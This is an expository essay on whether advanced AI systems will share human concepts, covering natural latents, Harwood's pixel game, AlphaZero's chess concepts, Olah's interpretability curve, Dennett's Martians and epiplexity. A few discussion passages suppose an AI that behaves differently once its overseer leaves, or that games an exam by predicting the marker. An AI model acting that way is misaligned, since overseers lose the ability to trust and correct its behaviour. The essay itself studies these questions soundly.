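The central theorem can help even when the stronger system predicts better. Suppose an AI notices that on bird days both cameras in the wood always photograph the same species, which people have missed. *Bird or mammal* no longer satisfies mediation, because the photographs on bird days share a species as well as a kind. But it still satisfies redundancy, since each photograph reveals the kind. Any mediator the AI uses therefore determines *bird or mammal*. For example, the AI might use the refined concepts *robin day*, *owl day* and *mammal day*.

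Suppose instead that people were wrong about the mammals, and bats are out on the same days as birds while squirrels are out only on the other days. The first photograph might then show a bat and the second a robin, so neither photograph reliably reveals whether the other animal is a bird or a mammal. Redundancy fails for that distinction, and the natural latent over the cameras becomes a redrawn concept, *winged animal or squirrel*. The human concept's survival thus depends on whether the regularity behind it holds in the better model, which does not depend directly on how much memory or computation that model uses.

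Small differences in prediction can also lead to very different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A communication line takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the two are unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but allows the same probability that the output is a copy. Only about 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's contains no information. Each latent fits its owner's beliefs to within about a billionth of a bit.

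This rules out a general guarantee that agents whose predictions are nearly the same, by the usual information-theoretic measure, have nearly the same natural latents. As a partial repair, Wentworth and Lorell built latents in which each agent redraws the messages at random according to its own beliefs. The two agents' latents still differ greatly in how much information they contain, but for any given value of the latent, the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what it implies about the messages. Wentworth and Lorell could extend this result beyond the example only with a weak bound that gets worse as the number of observables increases.

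A comment under the post suggests that such sensitivity may be correct. One short paper reporting a decisive experiment could make a neuroscientist adopt a rival theory of the brain and its concepts. Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by watching a single transmission, since a million matching bits would be overwhelming evidence of copying. The example is therefore most troubling when agents have seen different evidence, and a strong AI may have seen evidence that no person has.

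### Noise and the cost of sharing a concept

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be read from either observable and the observables are independent given that fact. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that a little noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin toss and Bob sees an exact copy of the result. The one bit they share is a natural latent. If a fresh toss replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only slightly, to 0.955 bits, but the amount that both can extract with certainty falls from one bit to zero. Every combination of results is now possible, so no informative rule can guarantee that the two will get the same answer.

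A variable that fully explains a noisy correlation must carry more information than the observables share. If Bob's copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two results share 0.531 bits, but the simplest variable that fully explains their correlation carries 0.873 bits. Some of the extra information cannot be recovered from either result alone.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), a sequel, works out how large this unrecoverable part must be. It defines Alice's remainder as what Bob's observation would add to her knowledge of the latent once she has her own, and Bob's remainder in the same way. For any latent and any two observables,

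Alice's remainder + Bob's remainder = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

So the remainders add up to the information the latent carries about both observables, minus what the observables share, plus any shared information the latent doesn't explain.

The problem can be solved exactly when the observables follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation ρ. For a latent that satisfies mediation exactly, the smallest possible remainder for each agent is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which is 0.46 bits at a correlation of 0.9. The remainder rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, then drops to zero if the observables become identical. A latent that leaves some of the correlation unexplained is easier to recover, but when the observables are nearly identical, the best balance between mediation and recoverability still leaves an error of about 0.2 bits on each.

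Half a bit also appears when Alice and Bob each watch a long run of flips of the same biased coin. Seeing Bob's run would double Alice's number of flips and so halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. She would gain half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are.

These errors limit how closely agents can share concepts, though often only modestly. At a correlation of 0.999, the observables share about 4.5 bits, and the remainder is still about half a bit. The remainder depends on how much the agents' views overlap, not on how much either can store or calculate. A person and an AI with identical computing power could therefore still have different versions of a concept if one sees the front of an object and the other sees the back.

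An agent could add irrelevant coin tosses to the latent *bird or mammal* without making it any worse at explaining the photographs. A looser definition of a natural latent allows this noise, while the definition based on redundancy does not, because Alice cannot recover Bob's private coin tosses. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved in 2025 that whenever a latent approximately meets the looser definition, another approximately meets the stricter one, but their proof contained an invalid step. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) used language models to find a new proof for two observables and had a computer check it in the formal language Lean.

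In Lorell's proof, the total error under the stricter definition is at most 1,771 times the total error under the looser one. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. The difference matters in practice because, with a factor of 96, a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a noise-free one with a total error of up to 0.96 bits, which is almost as much information as *bird or mammal* contains.

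### A guarantee that may be too expensive to use

Wentworth and Lorell use "determines" to mean that someone who knew one latent and could calculate without limit would have no uncertainty about the other. According to a footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, being "determined" in this sense may not imply being determined in any other sense. For example, the product of two prime numbers, each a thousand digits long, determines both primes. The entropy of the primes given the product is zero, but finding them could take an impractical amount of computation.

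An AI's internal state might likewise determine whether it is thinking about a bird without giving people any feasible way to find out. Whether anyone can use the translation then depends on limits on computation, which play no part in the theorem. Critics of Wentworth's programme consider this a serious gap, since the hope that natural abstractions will make AI systems easier to understand depends on short translations. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs an account of how minds encode their concepts. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), he accepts that a network could match human predictions and still have a totally different ontology, but he is encouraged by practical evidence from existing methods for reading networks, which suggests otherwise.

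Critics also object that the result depends on how one divides the world into observables. Suppose that two thermometers in a room give readings with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The room's temperature helps explain the information the readings share. But an observer could record the same data as the average of the two readings and the difference between them. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution, the average and the difference are independent, so they share no information for a latent to explain.

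Wentworth replies that physics provides a preferred division of the world. Causes act locally, and an agent's senses deliver information from one patch of space and time after another, so describing the world patch by patch is not arbitrary. This is plausible for thermometers but less clear for physics as a whole, where physicists routinely describe two bodies by their centre of mass and the distance between them. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) discusses condensation, a neighbouring theory that is also meant to specify when two agents will use the same latents. Its starting point is that many of an agent's concepts depend on its prior beliefs and on details of how it works, and its aim is to find conditions under which some concepts are more objective.

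Another objection to Wentworth's early theorems was that they described what information survives at an infinite distance, while most useful concepts apply over shorter ranges. A sled's speed, for example, matters at the bottom of the hill but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later found the finite case harder than he had expected. His 2025 theorems with Lorell largely answer the objection, since they apply to any two observables and give the size of the errors.

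The theorems do not show that the physical world has many natural latents, that these are much simpler than the systems they summarise, or that human words refer to them. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that something like the hypothesis must often be true for science to work as it does. This is evidence that useful summaries exist, but people with similar brains and senses produced all of that science.

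Experiments could address these questions, but critics complained in 2023 that Wentworth had reported hardly any. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he preferred finding the right theory quickly to building a case that others could not fault. Researchers could test the idea directly by searching data for natural latents before looking inside any network. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) that this is fairly easy under the looser definition, because it means finding three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. Researchers could then check whether networks of very different sizes represent these variables, and whether people have words for them.

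## The case that shared goals, senses and training text matter more

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that two minds use the same concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike, rather than because of facts about the world. Similar limits on memory and computation are one such likeness, and Harwood adds similarities in what the minds sense, encounter and want.

### Four ways in which minds can differ

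Harwood considers differences between systems one at a time and asks whether the systems would still share a concept. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first forms the concept *blue*. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not form the concept *Bulgaria*, because it lacks the brain for it. Honeybees respond to a dance that shows where to find flowers, but people have no concept of this dance until they study bees. Harwood points out that learning it took years of work by researchers who specifically wanted to understand bees.

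He expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to dismiss each case by saying the two systems were not similar enough. He says all these exemptions bring the hypothesis close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that systems share concepts if they are the same in every respect.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from biology. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, and that two systems agree to the extent that their senses, bodies, goals, surroundings and resources overlap. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three. Resources matter too, since a person would need a brain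 about ten times as large to see the whole visual field as sharply as its centre. But Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not have human representations, because the other differences would remain.

Differences between species are good evidence that animals can live in the same world without sharing concepts. They are weaker evidence about very capable AI systems, since a mantis shrimp does only a few things. The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to refute. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals might represent solid, impassable objects, but they would explain this by an overlap in the animals' constraints. There are so many constraints that researchers could probably find an overlap to explain almost any similarity. To test the hypothesis, they would have to specify in advance which constraint matters.

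### The pixel game

Harwood also describes a game in which he can change one thing while keeping the rest the same. An agent sees a 6 by 6 board of pixels, each black or white. It moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent gets one point for each black pixel in the top half and one for each white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

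One perfect strategy is a lookup table with a separate rule for each square and colour, such as "if the cursor is on the first square and the pixel is white, flip it and move on". With 36 squares and two colours, the table has 72 rules. A shorter program needs only four: flip white pixels in the top half, leave black ones there, flip black pixels in the bottom half, and leave white ones there. Unlike the table, this program uses the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*. Harwood argues that training with a heavy penalty on long programs would produce the short program, while training without the penalty might produce the table. The two systems would have the same senses, world and goal, but different limits would give them different concepts.

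So far, the game supports the argument from limits. Harwood then gives two agents the same penalty on long programs but different scoring rules. One agent still gets points for halves. The other gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square, so it should form the concepts *rim* and *middle* and have no use for *top half*.

| Region | Pixels | Best colour when playing for halves | Best colour when playing for the rim |
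|---|---|---|---|
| Top rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top middle | 8 | black | black |
| Bottom rim | 10 | white | white |
| Bottom middle | 8 | white | black |

These two pairs of concepts are unrelated. Ten of the 18 pixels in each half are on the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that earns all 36 points for halves earns 18 for the rim, the same as a random board earns on average. Two agents with identical limits would therefore have unrelated concepts because their goals differ.

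The game is a thought experiment set in a world with very little structure. If the starting colour of each pixel is independent of the others, the pixels have nothing in common for a natural latent to explain. A commenter similarly objects that *top half* and *rim* belong to the scoring rules, not the board. The same commenter suggests letting both agents play on one board. The agent playing for halves would then need the concepts *rim* and *middle* to predict which pixels its opponent will flip. This is a good reply to Harwood's claim that agents need similar goals to share concepts. It also suggests that an AI system that has to predict people has a reason to learn human concepts, whatever its own goals.

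### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth, replying under *Abstractions are not Natural*, accepted only one of Harwood's conditions, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He said that different senses do not prevent convergence, but that systems need to be more capable the more their senses differ. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak through her other senses. Her case is less clear because her teachers already had the concepts and could pass them on.

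Wentworth also says that systems with different constraints and goals should still converge, as long as those constraints and goals reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the systems actually acquire them. He said that a failure to converge under these conditions would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore rules something out, which answers the charge that it is trivial.

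Wentworth expects weaker or more specialised agents to use only some of the natural abstractions, and their senses and goals influence which ones. Both agents in the pixel game are highly specialised. An agent that had to be ready for either score would need to know which half a pixel is in and whether it is on the rim, so it would divide the board into the four regions in the table.

Harwood asked whether modeling the world without natural abstractions is impossible or just not useful. Wentworth replied that it is possible but takes far more resources. For example, a system could simulate everything at the quantum level, but it might need exponentially more computation, exponentially more training, or both. He said that a system could save resources by using concepts that don't fit the world, but it would make mistakes, and that reasoning both efficiently and correctly relies on natural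 abstractions.

This argument relies on limits, since a system with unlimited resources would have no reason to prefer reasoning that uses few of them. But it requires only finite resources, not equal ones. Harwood's 72-rule table already contains an abstraction, because each rule ignores the 35 pixels not under the cursor. A table with a separate entry for every possible board and cursor position would have 36 × 2³⁶ entries, or about 2.5 trillion. A system with a trillion times the memory needed for that table could store the equivalent table for an 8-by-8 board, but not for a 9-by-9 one. Systems with very different amounts of memory would therefore all have reason to ignore the pixels not under the cursor.

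*Top half* is much easier to do without. Removing it increases the program from four rules to 72, so a system with room for 18 times as many rules would not need the concept. On larger boards, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong for concepts that save an exponential amount of work but weak for those that save a modest amount. It does not establish how many human concepts are of each kind. Harwood also notes that the world could have an objective set of abstractions without most agents using them. Defenders would have to prove that agents fail to achieve their goals if they do not use these abstractions.

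### Equal limits with nothing in common

*The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) gives an exact, information-theoretic version of the point about goals. It analyses compressors that must each preserve information about a particular target. In one example, the source X has two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. One compressor's summary, U₁, must preserve a certain number of bits about X₁, and another's, U₂, must preserve a certain number of bits about X₂.

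If each has to preserve ten bits about its target, the shortest possible summary takes ten bits. To get it that short, the compressor cannot use any of its bits on the other part:

I(X₂; U₁ | X₁) = 0 and I(X₁; U₂ | X₂) = 0.

The first equation means that the summary U₁ adds no information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, U₁ gives no information about X₂ at all. Yang and colleagues conclude that a compressor working only from U₁ could never produce U₂. The two compressors keep nothing in common, even though they have the same source and the same limit.

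*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many possible colour-naming systems compress colours very efficiently without closely resembling any human system. This is a counterexample to the claim that minds with similar limits compress alike. Even with the same goal, equal limits may not produce the same concepts if several groupings work about equally well.

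Completely independent goals are an extreme case, since most creatures have some needs in common. Suppose the source has three independent parts of ten bits each, which describe food, predators and the weather. One animal mainly needs to know about food, the other mainly needs to know about the weather, and both have some need to know about predators. If each can store only ten bits, one stores the part about food and the other the part about the weather, so they share nothing. If each can store 20 bits, both also store the part about predators. Looser limits then make the two animals more alike, whereas the argument from limits implies that they should become less alike.

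### One task or several

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested how goals affect networks that learn about the same world, made up of 5,075 real cities. The networks saw only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, never a map or coordinates. The seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities and judging whether two line segments cross.

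Networks that learned different tasks arranged the cities very differently. For example, those that learned distances formed thread-like patterns, while those that learned angles formed a two-dimensional surface. Even networks that learned the same task differed substantially when they started from different random settings. The same design and the same world were therefore not enough to produce the same representation.

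Networks that learned two or three tasks were much more alike than networks that learned only one, even when they had no task in common. On a standard measure of representational similarity that runs from 0 to 1, their average score levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers that Park compared. Better performance does not explain the difference, because almost all the single-task networks had also learned their task accurately. The exception was judging whether line segments cross, which networks could learn only alongside another task.

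The single-task networks support Harwood's claim that goals shape concepts, and the networks trained on several tasks support Wentworth's claim that more general agents converge. However, all seven tasks depended on the same coordinates, so a map was useful for all of them. If some tasks had involved the cities' locations and others their ages, there would have been much less reason to expect networks without a common task to converge. Park also tested only one type of network. A simple calculation could recover the coordinates from most of the single-task networks, so many of them may have had similar information about location but arranged it differently.

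### Concepts that models may have copied

Language models are more directly connected to people than the agents in Harwood's game are, because they learn from human writing. They may have copied concepts such as *bird* from that writing. If so, a model could have human concepts even if its own limits, senses and goals would never have led it to them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that different networks form similar representations because of structure in their data, and notes that language data comes directly from people.

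Training on pictures does not completely avoid the problem of shared data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds common structure in language models and vision models, whose training data has very little direct overlap. Yet it acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world in large models. Bosch and colleagues observe that people took most of the photographs, usually of human surroundings, and chose the categories that many vision models learn. They conclude that current models and people all have a human-centred Umwelt, and that researchers need to compare models with much more varied data, designs and goals.

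Models can readily copy human tendencies from text. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. ChatGPT and another language model, Qwen, showed loss aversion even after reading text that explicitly described it as a bias. When the models read detailed scientific reports, the size of the bias in the report predicted the size of the models' bias. However, these experiments tested choices, and the text was in the prompt instead of the training data, so they don't show that models copy concepts such as *bird* from their training text.

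### Telling copying from convergence

Arbitrary concepts can help show whether a system copied its concepts from people or developed them independently. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that *distance* is a natural abstraction and the *metre* is not, since other cultures measured in yards and cubits. A system that copied its concepts from people should have both, while one that developed them independently should have *distance* but would be very unlikely to have a unit exactly as long as the metre.

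Another approach is to remove a concept from the training text and test whether the model forms it anyway. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained only on text written before a cutoff date. To check that no later text had slipped in, the researchers tested the models on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. As expected, the descriptions became increasingly hard for the models to predict for events from around the cutoff date onwards. Researchers could give such a model the problems that led Shannon to his measure of information in 1948, for example, and see whether it arrives at a similar concept. If it did, it could not have copied that concept, though it would have drawn on many ideas from its training text.

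Chess allows researchers to remove human examples from training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) considers whether networks learn human concepts only because they learn from human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from, and it plays better than any person. McGrath and colleagues gave the network positions from 100,000 human games and tried to predict human concepts, such as whether a player threatens checkmate, from its internal activity.

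Researchers could predict many human chess concepts more accurately from the activity of AlphaZero's network than from the raw description of the board. They could also use this activity to account for over 75% of the variation in the overall scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gave to the positions. These scores combine many human chess concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility. The results were very similar when AlphaZero learned the game again from scratch.

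AlphaZero's limits are also quite different from a person's. It trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about four billion positions, counting repeats. A person studying one position per second without a break would need about 130 years to cover that many. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that neither human examples nor similar limits are necessary for human-like concepts. It is not evidence against the importance of shared goals, because AlphaZero and human players have the same goal of winning the game.

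The match with human concepts was incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation. A network's activity can contain information about a concept without the network using it to choose a move. The method also searches for concepts that people have already defined, so it could not have revealed any alien concepts AlphaZero might have.

Language models cannot learn language without human examples, so Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, used made-up words assigned to colours at random. They gave a language model some examples, had it name the full set of colours, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the categories became more efficient and more like human ones, although only Google's Gemini 2.0 produced the wide range of naming systems found in human languages. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude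 that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and are not merely mimicking their training data.

The models could not have copied the made-up words, but they had already been trained on a lot of text about colours. They may have learned the bias from human text, or attached a made-up word to a category they had already learned, such as *blue*.

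## The case that stronger systems will leave human concepts behind

Even if language models took their concepts from human writing, stronger successors might replace those concepts with better ones, much as astronomers stopped counting the Sun as a planet. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has predicted something far more drastic, calling AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" in a passage that John Wentworth quotes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10–20%.

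Yudkowsky's comment under the post is more moderate. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what actions are possible, and the least in concepts that depend on how the thinker works, such as "easy to understand". Minsky, too, allowed that very advanced minds might drift away from human concepts. Neither prediction specifies how much stronger a system would have to be for its concepts to diverge, and the arguments for such predictions imply very different answers.

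### Olah's curve

Chris Olah studies what happens inside neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a graph that Olah uses to predict how well people will be able to understand networks as they get stronger. Hubinger stresses that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

The curve starts high because people can easily read very simple models. A basic model of house prices, for instance, may just add a fixed amount for each square metre. Olah's theory is that the curve then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, and the curve rises until models reach about human level. Beyond that, Olah expects it to fall again as models move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

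On this account, loosening a network's computational limits at first makes its concepts more like people's. Suppose a small network has room for only one test for birds, such as "small shape against the sky". It will count bats and kites as birds and reject penguins. A larger network can combine tests for beaks, feathers and wings, which brings it closer to the human concept.

If only similar limits led to similar concepts, we would expect the match between models' concepts and people's to peak at human level. But Olah explains the rise by saying that better models track the real thing more closely, which gives no reason for the match to end at human level unless human concepts are themselves confused. A stronger model could then improve on them, as people improve on "small shape against the sky".

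*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the curve's final fall is unlikely for everyday concepts such as *bird* and *dog*, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It points out that people today have very different concepts of fundamental physics from the ancient Greeks, but much the same concept of a dog. It predicts that advanced AI will invent new concepts in physics and mathematics, and also for specialised activities. Nobody needed the concept of a pawn before chess existed, and AI systems may take up activities that people have never done.

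The history of physics is better evidence that concepts get redrawn than that they become alien to humans. As the essay says, a modern physicist who travelled back to the year 500 would have great difficulty explaining electronics, but people eventually learned the concepts, and students now learn them in a few years.

Hubinger illustrates the rise in the curve with two image-recognition networks. InceptionV1 is more accurate than AlexNet, and Olah found its concepts easier to interpret. However, InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters, arranged in more layers, so the improvement did not come from having more parameters. Hubinger gives no example of the final fall. He suspects that it would appear only because the graph is based on an unaided human judge, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand stronger models. Researchers can test the rise by comparing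 larger and smaller models with people, and the fall by checking whether people can learn concepts from superhuman systems.

### Martians who predict people from physics

Olah's prediction is about systems somewhat stronger than people, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered a predictor with no practical limits. People usually predict what someone will do by working out what that person believes and wants, then assuming they will act sensibly. Dennett (1981) calls this the intentional stance in *True Believers* and discusses an objection to it by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

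Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of subatomic particles. They would know days in advance which ink marks would record the closing Dow Jones average, without using the concepts *broker*, *bid* or *belief*. Engineers can understand a thermostat without supposing it wants the room warm. Perhaps people likewise have beliefs only from the viewpoint of observers too limited to follow the physics.

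Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have dialled with a different finger, or another broker could have made the call, and the market would have reacted the same way. Countless different physical events amount to ordering 500 shares, and a Martian who does not group them misses something true about the market.

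Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. To a Martian without the concept of belief, the human's success would look like magic.

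Dennett makes a good case that the pattern exists for any observer, limited or not, but this doesn't show that the Martians would use it. They could discover that the choice of finger makes no difference by repeating their calculation for every finger, since calculation takes them no effort. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that an agent can recover certain concepts, but not that the agent will use them.

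Dennett also argues, without relying on computational limits, that Martians who observe, theorise and communicate must think of themselves as having beliefs and aims. They must therefore have these concepts, even if they fail to apply them to people. Yudkowsky, however, expects the largest differences in the concepts a mind applies to itself. Both could be right, because *belief* and *desire* are very general, while *easy to understand* depends on what a particular mind finds hard to compute. And a system that only makes predictions might not need to represent itself at all.

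### When a real pattern is worth using

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if the sender lists every dot. The picture contains a pattern if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Suppose the picture shows five black bars, but a random 25% of the dots have the wrong colour. An efficient list of the errors takes about 730 bits, and a description of the bars takes only a few more. The total is below 900, so the bars are real by this test.

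A real pattern may not be worth using. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones relies on a simple pattern and treats everything else as noise. Brown has found a further regularity in that noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but must calculate much more.

Suppose that each bet wins or loses a dollar. Jones places 100 bets an hour and wins 67% of them, while Brown has time for only ten and wins 95%. Jones makes $34 an hour and Brown makes $9. If a computer lets Brown place 100 bets an hour too, he makes $90. The better choice of pattern therefore depends on how much calculation the bettor can do in an hour. However, Brown's pattern consists of Jones's pattern plus some detail, so a bettor who switches to it refines the old concept without abandoning it.

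Dennett thinks that two patterns can also conflict. Jones and Brown might have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well, but they fail on different occasions, and there may be no deeper fact about Ella that makes one of them correct. Jones and Brown could disagree in this way even if they had the same resources.

### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

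In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an AI version of the Martians. It models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. The model includes the fields that make up people, but the AI never reasons with the concept *person*. Anyone translating an instruction into the AI's terms would have to specify it at the quantum level.

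A commenter objected that such a capable AI could easily translate, just as a physicist can answer a question about mechanics without bringing in relativity. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that the AI would have no reason to. It could simulate the results of each sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the sound that led to the outcome it wanted. In an exam, it could predict which answer the examiner would mark as correct instead of thinking about what the question meant.

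Another commenter argued that even if an AI behaves as though it understands people, its use of nonhuman concepts matters when no person is present. While an overseer is there, the AI can predict the overseer's actual reactions. Once the overseer leaves, it has to rely on what it learned about what the overseer *would* accept, and it may extend this to new situations in ways that people would find bizarre. The first half of this reasoning also drew the objection that an AI that learned to predict philosophers' writing from quantum fields would have had a lot of practice at inferring human opinions from those fields.

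Wentworth said that presumably nobody expects a strong AI to work like this, and the commenter who defended the scenario agreed that the calculations were intractable. On an ordinary computer, a complete quantum description of n particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers, so a trillion times more memory would allow only about 40 more particles. A quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth, but it would still need roughly one component for each particle. The scenario describes a mind with practically no limits, and a system could be vastly more capable than people without coming close to that.

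### Structure that only a stronger observer can find

A system does not need unlimited computation to notice things that people miss. Dennett notes that a computer's "random" numbers are not random under his definition, because a short program generates them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to develop a measure of information that depends on how much computation the observer can do.

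A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a random string of k bits, called the seed, into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

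Finzi and colleagues consider an observer with a time limit T who wants the shortest description of some data X. The observer chooses

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where P must be able to generate data and calculate probabilities within the time limit. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues then define

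S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Both can change when the observer gets more time.

For the output of a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time finds

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

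where ε is the negligible advantage and c is a constant. In other words, the output looks like almost pure noise. Its Shannon entropy is only k, because Shannon's measure ignores the cost of computation. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, the difference is roughly this:

| Observer | Structure found | What looks random |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to polynomial time | almost none | about 1,000,000 bits |
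| Unlimited | the generator's short program | 256 bits |

The unlimited observer can try every seed, so it could sort strings by the seed that produced them. People could not apply that concept. But each extra bit in the seed doubles the search, so a computer a trillion times faster can handle seeds only about 40 bits longer and still could not find the 256-bit seed.

With a shorter seed, a machine could find structure that an unaided person never would. A person who tested one 60-bit seed per second would need about 37 billion years to try them all, while a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about one second. But the machine could then tell people the seed, and they could run the generator to check it. Because people could verify the structure this way, it would not be alien in the strict sense.

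Finzi and colleagues observed similar exponential growth in the computation that trained networks needed. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and change according to a fixed rule. Under their rule, known as rule 30, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the results soon look random. The networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps, with some of the starting cells hidden. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible, apparently by going through every combination of hidden cells, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number hidden.

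Ordinary data may also contain structure that current systems miss. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a large set of small images, and the networks found no pattern in over 99% of the information. A stronger system might find patterns in some of it. Nobody can rule this out in general, because a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that, above a certain level of complexity, no one can prove that a particular string lacks a shorter description.

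### When more computation makes a concept unnecessary

More computation can also remove the need for a concept. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is on or off. A square with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, one with exactly two stays as it is, and any other will be off. A five-square pattern called the glider moves diagonally by one square every four steps. Gliders are not part of the rule, and Dennett points out that nothing moves at the level of the rule, where squares only switch on and off.

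In Conway's Game of Life, someone who has the concept *glider* can work out that a glider will move a million squares in four million steps if nothing gets in its way. An observer with enough computing power to apply the game's rule four million times doesn't need the concept. A weaker observer needs more concepts, because it must learn about gliders, other moving or stationary patterns, and what happens when they collide.

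Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this. A process is emergent if a weaker and a stronger observer find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the weaker one finds more, and the difference grows with the size of the grid. They demonstrated the effect in rule 54, another cellular automaton that produces gliders, but have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

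Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as computation increased. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

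This is the clearest case of a looser limit making concepts such as *glider* unnecessary. But the stronger networks replaced them with something people can also understand, Rule 54 itself. The rule fits in a table with eight entries, one for each combination of states of a cell and its two neighbours, and a person can learn it in a minute.

The threshold can also be very high. A machine in the Game of Life that could play chess might cover about ten trillion squares. Dennett estimates that predicting its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10¹⁸ updates. Someone who knew that the machine was playing chess could look for a good move instead, which would give a less certain prediction but take far less computation.

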